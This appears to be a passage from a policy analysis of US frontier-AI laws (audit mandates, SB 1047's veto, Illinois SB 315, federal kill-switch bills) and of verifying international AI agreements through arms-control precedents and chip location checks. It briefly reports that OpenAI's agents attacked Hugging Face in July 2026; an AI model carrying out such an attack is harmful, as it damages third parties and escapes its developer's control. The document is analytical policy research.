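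| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Mandatory | Commerce Secretary may suspend a model | Obernolte, Trahan and co-sponsors from both parties | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary may order a shutdown | Mandatory | Shutdown order | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Proposed |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Mandatory | Release generally waits for required fixes | Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler | In committee |

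The only two measures in force are voluntary. MeriTalk reports that the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September 2026 accord. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord opened the door to future regulation but dealt largely with voluntary steps, including audits. The accord sets no penalty for a company that disregards an auditor's findings, though the company might lose the president's goodwill.

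The draft Great American AI Act would go further than Illinois. Audits would take place twice a year instead of once, and would assess whether a developer's safety plan is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. A federal centre would license auditors, read their results and discipline bad auditors. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Commerce Secretary could restrict development, release or even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

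The American AI Security Act is the closest of these bills to the pre-release testing that pollsters ask about. The National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects companies if the agency stalls, but it would also let models through by default if the agency were understaffed.

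### The fall of SB 1047

California came close to a much stronger law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it did not apply to copies that others had downloaded.

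The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* shows that the original bill would also have created a new regulator, a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department, to review yearly certifications from developers. Companies objected to the regulator and to the enforcement powers. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped or rewrote parts that it considered burdensome or likely to antagonise people, including what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement". It did not want the state to penalise a company for an inadequate safety plan before anyone had suffered harm.

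Wiener gave way on much of this on 15 August. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The bill also no longer named full shutdown or deletion among the orders a court could make, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary published by the bill's supporters. Six days later Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, who was under pressure to reject the bill, that the result was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had wanted. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

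California legislators passed SB 1047 overwhelmingly, according to Michigan Public (2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. According to Legal Dive, he said a California-only approach might be warranted if it were based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

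Newsom's main stated reason for his 2024 veto, that the bill focused on large models, doesn't fit with his signing of SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also applies only to models above a computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies, but it leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and broad liability. Michigan Public also reports his concern that strict rules could burden California's leading companies in a global race. That concern fits both decisions better than his objection about small models, although he may simply have changed his mind by 2025.

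### How Illinois got its audits

Illinois passed the annual audit requirement that California had dropped. The sponsors of SB 315, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, copied most of the bill from the New York and California laws and added the audit, which let them present a familiar bill with one new duty. It also helped that companies already had to prepare most of the same documents for the other two states.

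OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill throughout. Companies that fear a different law in every state have a reason to help write similar ones. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the company still preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction if their laws matched. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the American population and 40% of the country's AI market.

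The dispute centered on the audit clause. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that the state would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Didech answered that lawmakers had looked for capable auditors and found both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, and the clause stayed in.

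According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the sponsors also accepted changes to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audits. The changes set out who could serve as an auditor, what the report must contain and how companies could protect secrets. They also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. The Senate then passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and blamed Congress for leaving the work to the states.

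Wiener's concessions on SB 1047 removed the regulator and weakened enforcement, but the bill still required companies to meet a safety standard that the state could dispute. The Illinois concessions mostly defined and delayed the audit, and the bill did not need large concessions because it required less from the start. Under the act, a developer must publish a plan on ten listed subjects and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it has done so. The act does not say how strict the plan must be.

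Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped to shape the bill, conceded to WTOP News that a developer could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four and have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". Michael Power warned about this kind of audit, which examines an organisation's controls instead of its work. Such an audit still has some value, because a company that breaks its published promises under commercial pressure would have to explain why.

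The act goes some way towards protecting the auditor's independence, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome finding and hire someone else.

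### California's rules for auditors

Two months after Illinois, California adopted rules for auditors without requiring any audits. Trade groups had called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for both audits and auditors. The Assembly committee concluded in its analysis that the main obstacle to audit laws was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create one.

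California legislators narrowed SB 813 before passing it. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for practice well above it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field using AI. The committee suggested more staff and expert working groups. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the working groups and drops the commission. An existing state agency will instead recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law now explicitly allows companies to operate in California without hiring one or undergoing an audit.

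AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The main conditions, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, are that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, must keep their records for ten years, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company during the past year. The last rule resembles the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

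If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, a court may consider the company's voluntary audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Mondaq's lawyers think courts might treat it as a mitigating factor. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for an audit, but it also gives any company a reason to look for an easy one, which makes the rules on auditors more important.

### The opponents' objections and the replies

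Critics of audit laws argue mainly that the standards are immature. They have a point, because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and there is little general agreement yet on how to audit a frontier developer. But the trade groups' position is awkward, because TechNet joined the letter that complained about missing standards and then opposed SB 813, which would have created some. TechNet says California standards would add to a patchwork, with Ohio and Connecticut pursuing their own schemes. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance made a similar argument to the governor, saying that national and international standards are still in development and a state version could conflict with them.

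The Alliance for Secure AI replied that the usual alternative, writing technical requirements into a statute, is worse because the requirements may be obsolete before they take effect, whereas an agency can revise them. An opponent could still reasonably prefer to wait for international standards, but companies would keep judging their own work until then, and nobody can say how long that will be.

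The more practical objection is that there are too few auditors. Didech's reply relies on accounting firms, but Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Latham advises developers to start looking for auditors now. Postponing the audit requirement gives the market time to grow, and guaranteed customers give firms a reason to enter it. Anthropic's proposals this year, which the Assembly committee quotes, include funding evaluators with government or pooled industry money so that they don't depend on any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California set up such a fund.

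The main protection against compliance costs is the revenue threshold, which exempts small firms. California tells its agency to accept existing audits that meet similar requirements, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest changes to meet the overlapping parts of the Illinois act. Nobody yet knows what the audits will cost, since the first ones are more than a year away.

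Competition with China has been the most influential argument against regulation in Washington. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation, and links to a post in which President Trump wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Supporters of regulation reply by comparing AI to cars and aircraft. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants a regime like the one for aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and power to block dangerous models. Didech has said that cars and air travel kept their benefits when governments added safeguards.

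The China argument depends on how much a particular rule would delay developers, which those analogies don't show. Illinois's audit happens once a year and doesn't hold up any release, so it could hardly give China a lead. The American AI Security Act could delay each new model by up to 60 days. The argument is a serious objection to a rule that delays releases, though the bill's deadline partly answers it, and a much weaker objection to an annual audit. Yet politicians usually make it about regulation in general.

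### What might explain which rules pass

The table compares the state measures on some of the features that might matter.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it covers auditors |
| Developers must have outside audits | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developers must be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
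| Time from signature to main duties | None | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 16 to 28 months |
| Result | Veto | Law | Law | Law | Law |

Limiting a bill's scope is not enough to get it enacted, since the vetoed bill was limited too. It may still be necessary, because a law that covered every small firm would have drawn much more opposition. Laws that require audits seem to get a delayed start. SB 53 required no audits and took effect in three months, while Illinois allowed 18 months before the first audits. But a governor can shorten a delay, as Newsom did on 18 September when he ordered his agencies to complete much of the work on SB 813 and AB 1405 about a year early.

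Every audit that a state has required or regulated relies on private auditors, and government testing exists only where companies agree to it. British participants in Blösser and Weihrauch's experiment favoured the reverse. Legislators have other reasons to prefer private firms, which cost the state little and spare it from hiring scarce experts. But SB 1047 was vetoed even though it relied on private auditors and no longer included a government regulator.

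The largest developers supported the Illinois bill, while SB 1047 had only a hesitant letter from Anthropic and faced wide opposition. Industry support is the most obvious explanation for the bills' different outcomes, but companies may also back a bill because it is mild, or because they expect it to pass and want a say in it. Anthropic's position also changed between the two bills. In March 2024 it wanted standards for outside testing to develop through trial and error, and by June 2026 Amodei was calling for binding rules. When trade groups disagreed with the leading developers, legislators sided with the developers. TechNet lost in Illinois, and both TechNet and the Business Software Alliance lost in California.

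Political spending is also harder to trace than public positions. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. In November 2025 the fund named Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target. New York's governor signed the act a month later anyway, but such a threat may work better on legislators who haven't yet written a bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A list of enacted laws can't show the effect of either group's spending, because it omits any bills the spending prevented.

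Pritzker, Edly-Allen and McNerney all cited the lack of a federal law as the states' reason to act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI, which removed one source of conflicting rules for companies. The question of whether federal law should preempt state law has held up agreement in Congress.

Pritzker signed SB 315, the strongest law, on 6 July 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The law's sponsors cited earlier events, including an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos from the public. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it three days after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but its audit terms date from a June draft. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared after the attack. In September, Senators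 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the attacks when they pressed for a vote on their bill to set up a federal testing programme, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess.

California is a better example of events influencing policy. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office linked SB 813 to that week's warnings from AI company staff. But the Senate had cast its final vote on 30 August, before those warnings. Senate support had risen from 31–7 to 37–0, but the bill had also become weaker, so the July attack may not be the reason. Newsom's order of 18 September looks more like a response to events. It asked experts to advise by mid-November on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" that the government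 could verify. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. But he issued the order less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, so alarm and electoral pressure are hard to separate.

Electoral pressure probably contributed little to the Illinois law, because legislators passed it in May, when congressional staff still expected AI to decide few votes. But by November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were more concerned about buildings and electricity than audits.

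There are too few cases to separate these factors statistically. The Illinois law was narrow and delayed, relied on private auditors, had the backing of the leading developers, copied existing laws, and passed in a state whose governor wanted it. SB 1047 differed in several of these ways and was also the first bill of its kind. Newsom decided three of the five cases in the table, so a change of governor can't explain differences among those three, but the conclusions depend on his calculations. The drafters of later bills also learned from the veto, so the cases aren't independent.

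Bills that never reach a governor would provide better evidence. A researcher could collect every state bill on frontier AI, record which ones started with an audit clause, and track when each clause survived, changed or disappeared. The four California bills that lost their audit clauses are a start. If clauses survived mainly where legislators had added a delay, or where a large developer had testified in favour, this comparison would be much more informative than comparing a veto with a signature.

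### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, so more states may follow Illinois before Congress acts.

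A Democratic majority alone doesn't make an audit law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans. Two dozen members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and several of the leading bills have Republican sponsors. But Trump still favours self-policing, and Nat Purser, whose institute supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press in December only that she saw "real dealmaking potential".

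Lawmakers have yet to agree on whether a federal law should override state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may take a new version of the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for companies whose AI systems help to build their successors. Illinois lets developers comply with its law by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own. If Congress overrode every state law without requiring audits, Illinois's audit requirement, the only one in the US for frontier developers, would end before the first audit took place.

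## Acceptance of chip checks and of verification between states

Illinois can require an AI company to hire an auditor, but no authority can require the United States or China to accept inspections. If the two countries agreed to limit dangerous models, each would have to let the other check its compliance, and either could refuse to admit inspectors.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states so often refuse arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Where no arrangement does both, the two sides keep arming, even if both would be better off stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40%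 of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Iraq shows that even a state with a lot to hide can reasonably fear that inspections will be used for spying. Its government obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, partly because the inspectors wanted access to the agencies that guarded Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those agencies.

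An example with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail when both sides want it. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught. Cheating has no expected gain when the chance of detection, *p*, satisfies 5*p* ≥ 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least two-thirds. If each visit by inspectors has a 20% chance of finding a violation, *n* visits have a chance of 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Four visits give 59% and five give 67%, so the other side insists on five. But the agreement is worth only 4 to the inspected state, and each visit exposes secrets worth 1, so that state will accept at most four.

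Better inspections could make the deal workable. If each visit had a 40% chance of success, three visits would be enough. If each exposed only half as many secrets, the inspected state could tolerate eight visits. The two sides could also agree on a narrower rule that is less tempting to break. If the gain from cheating fell to 5, a 50% chance of detection would be enough, and four visits would provide it.

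AI inspections probably risk giving away more than missile inspections do, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, while one who sees a missile still has to build one. Much of a developer's lead also lies in training methods that rivals could use as soon as they learned them.

### Nuclear treaties from 1963 to 1999

In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed over how many inspection visits to allow. Seismographs of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected them of wanting to spy.

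Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year in a letter of 19 December 1962. President John F. Kennedy replied nine days later that the United States had already lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 to between 8 and 10. The Americans later lowered it to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had hinted that three would be enough, and he complained that he had persuaded his own government to make an offer that Washington then rejected.

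The treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory, for instance by collecting fallout. It left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. Both countries then moved their testing underground and exploded hundreds more bombs. An AI agreement limited to what satellites can detect might similarly push forbidden training into smaller data centres.

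The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

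Even then, inspectors could visit only the places the treaty allowed. The United States had asked for much broader access. But when the Soviet Union became willing to accept intrusive inspections, American agencies and defence contractors began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own plants, and the United States reduced its demands.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile, part of which looked like part of a banned one. Inspectors could X-ray a section of the missile inside its canister to identify its type while other details stayed secret. The US and Soviet governments still argued about how to use the X-ray machine, and in March 1990 Soviet officials let missiles leave the factory without a scan.

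In one respect, the INF Treaty was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. It banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one would prove a violation, whereas the chips that could train a forbidden model also have many permitted uses. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to ban the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. It provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world, and for an inspection if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council voted for one. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor, 51 against, and 67 needed for approval.

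Opponents argued that a country could hide a small test, for example by muffling it in a large underground cavity. Days before the vote, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small tests precisely. Professional societies of American seismologists said the treaty could be verified. In 2002, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that a country could not be confident of hiding a test above one or two kilotons, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

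The two sides were therefore arguing partly about what instruments could detect and partly about how small a hidden test had to be before it stopped mattering, a question that can't be settled with instruments. Doubts about verification may not have decided the vote, because senators also doubted that American weapons would stay reliable without tests, and many Republicans didn't want to give President Bill Clinton a victory. Public support didn't decide it either, since 82% of Americans favoured the treaty in a poll by the Mellman Group and Wirthlin Worldwide that June.

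### Which ways of verifying an AI agreement are ready

Two reports assess how states could verify an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report also draws on the literature and conversations with experts. Both reports cover only large-scale computing, and neither includes tests of the methods.

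| Method | How ready the reports think it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now | States must let them in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | A state may have few accomplices, all loyal and good at lying |
| Spying by national intelligence agencies | Already in use; may need no consent | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |
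| Devices attached to chips or their connections | Need research, but some could fit existing chips; one type might take under two years | Both sides must trust the device |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Need research | Checking the results probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Security functions inside chips | Some are already common, but not strong enough to rely on | A state may not trust the chip's maker |

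Verification methods that rely on people are ready, but the devices and chip functions that would reveal least to people still need research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the devices and chip functions until that research makes substantial progress. They think the human methods could give some assurance with little preparation, but can't say how much assurance.

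Most of the unfinished methods support a kind of bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". For example, a data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares what the chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs, check the total with power meters, and account for 20.6 million chip-hours. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million, the missing 1 million are too few for one.

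However, five data centres with the same gap could have done it together, and Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for spreading one training run over many sites are improving. The inspectors also need somewhere to rerun the jobs without either side stealing the other's code, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both governments trust "a tall order".

An agreement could pass all these checks without making anyone safer. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a model used less than a certain amount of computing, or scored below a certain level on a test, but that neither would show that the model is harmless.

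The reports cover political will in less detail. Scher and Thiergart assume it exists and conclude that states could then probably verify many agreements, even at short notice. Baker and colleagues argue that a shared threat can bring rivals together quickly, and give the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. But two months after that crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about inspections in their letters. The crisis helped to produce a treaty, though the treaty did not include on-site inspections.

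Both reports suggest that better methods could make governments more willing to accept verification. That is plausible, because a government can hardly agree to an inspection that nobody knows how to carry out. But the INF Treaty's X-ray machine began work only after the treaty was in force, when both leaders had already decided they wanted the agreement.

### The dispute over locating chips

The chip check closest to becoming law would verify the location of exported AI chips, and it involves no treaty. Some American lawmakers want it because smugglers get around US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, would have to build or run the check, and its foreign customers would have to accept it.

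In the version that times a chip's reply to a trusted server, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that fast can't be in mainland China. A slow reply could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is congested, so someone would still have to go and look.

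In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, proposed rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Independent experts told Reuters that the tracking technology existed. Foster's plan went further than the bill that eight House members introduced that month, which dealt with location (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location checks on the chips it covered (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

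Supporters said the location check would cost little and catch smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location too would need little technical change. It says prototypes work on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations replied that companies should validate the technology on a global scale before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody would deploy the technology on that scale without the law.

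Nvidia first denied that there was a problem to solve. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In August the company's chief security officer, David Reber, objected more broadly in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way into a chip, or a way to switch it off remotely, would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology.

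Reber's example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. That year a Time and CNN poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the plan after hearing it described. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government dropped the plan.

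The comparison is good evidence against a backdoor but weaker evidence against a location check, which need not let anyone read data or turn off a chip. Reber himself distinguished optional software that a customer controls from functions built into the hardware. But Foster's plan had combined tracking with a way to disable chips, which made it easy for opponents to treat the two as the same.

China also treated chip tracking and backdoors as one issue. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and experts' claims that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely, and it asked for documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

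This seems to support Nvidia's warning, because a proposal alone had made its chips look suspect to a buyer. But Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume only about two weeks earlier. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much its officials believed the risk was real.

Nvidia couldn't easily have proved its denial. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a government that suspects a foreign chip must take the maker's word or stop buying.

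### From location checks to a choice of checks

The Chip Security Act gained support as it became more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July, listed several ways to comply. Someone could inspect the buyer's site periodically, an American company that kept control of the chips could certify that none was missing, or the chips could answer signals from a trusted server. The Commerce Secretary could also approve other methods.

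The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, still described a choice between audits, legal statements and trackers (CBO, 2026). It found that the cost to private companies would fall below the threshold at which it flags a mandate as costly.

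The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that same month. But Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

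Nvidia's products make his account easier to believe. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

The softer bill was easier to accept but may catch fewer missing chips, because it relies on companies to certify that none are missing. The case that drew the most attention in Washington in late 2026 involved a customer whose chips Nvidia was supposed to have accounted for.

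### Chip controls after the Nvidia affair

In July 2026 US lawmakers moved to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China; and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported China's objection.

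On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Investigators were already examining whether Megaspeed had helped restricted Nvidia chips reach China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang admitted an affair with the executive, Alice Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

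Huang's position on smuggling also changed. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia had said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By comparison, the government had by May licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia had objected to functions that customers do not control, but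 it now makes some customers accept one. The tool still differs from a hidden switch in the hardware, because it is software that Nvidia supplies and customers know about.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December it had not become law, but it had passed the stage at which the White House and Nvidia had blocked a similar measure a year earlier. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the three bills needed, approved them on the day of Huang's hearing. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill.

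The affair probably improved the bill's chances more than it changed anyone's mind about location checks. The committee had voted 42 to 0 seven months before the story broke, and the chip bills had joined the defence debate in July. But the opposition then weakened. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in the Business Times, argues that the hawks' best opponent has become the best example for their case.

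Voters may be more divided than that committee, since export controls had one of the wider party gaps in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Voters who want fewer chips to reach China also won't necessarily accept a particular way of tracking them.

A location check would miss one of the leaks that alarmed senators. In his opening statement, Scott complained that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check wouldn't flag those chips because they are where they should be. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals in November, and the AI Overwatch Act would add to it.

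At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. If she is right, the episode weakens the case for the options that rely on a company's word. Chips that answered a server directly would have been harder to miscount, provided nobody had extracted their secret keys.

The chip bills could also make verification between the two states harder. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market. If he is right, Chinese data centres will fill with chips that contain no American check and that only China can inspect. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, think export controls help, because concentrating advanced chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must agree to monitoring.

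Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States instead sell more chips but verify how buyers use them. Congress is moving toward tighter limits on sales. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, a provision that may come from a different draft of the bill.

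### What might make a check acceptable

Proposals for chip checks and verification usually include some combination of four features meant to persuade the inspected party to accept inspection. Each feature has a precedent, but none involves two rival states and an AI chip.

| Feature | Why it might help | Closest real test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow function: the chip reports only its rough location and cannot be switched off | Limits what the other side can learn or do | China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 | Nvidia's assurance did not remove the suspicion |
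| Open design: anyone can examine the plans | Outsiders can look for hidden functions | The Clipper chip, whose encryption method was secret | A closed design failed, which does not show that an open one would succeed |
| Equal obligations: each side accepts the checks it asks for | Removes the charge that inspection is a way to gain an advantage | INF Treaty | Both sides accepted intrusive inspections |
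| Joint inspection of equipment: both sides examine the device before use | Shows that it is not a spying tool | British–Norwegian trials of a warhead detector | Worked between friendly states |

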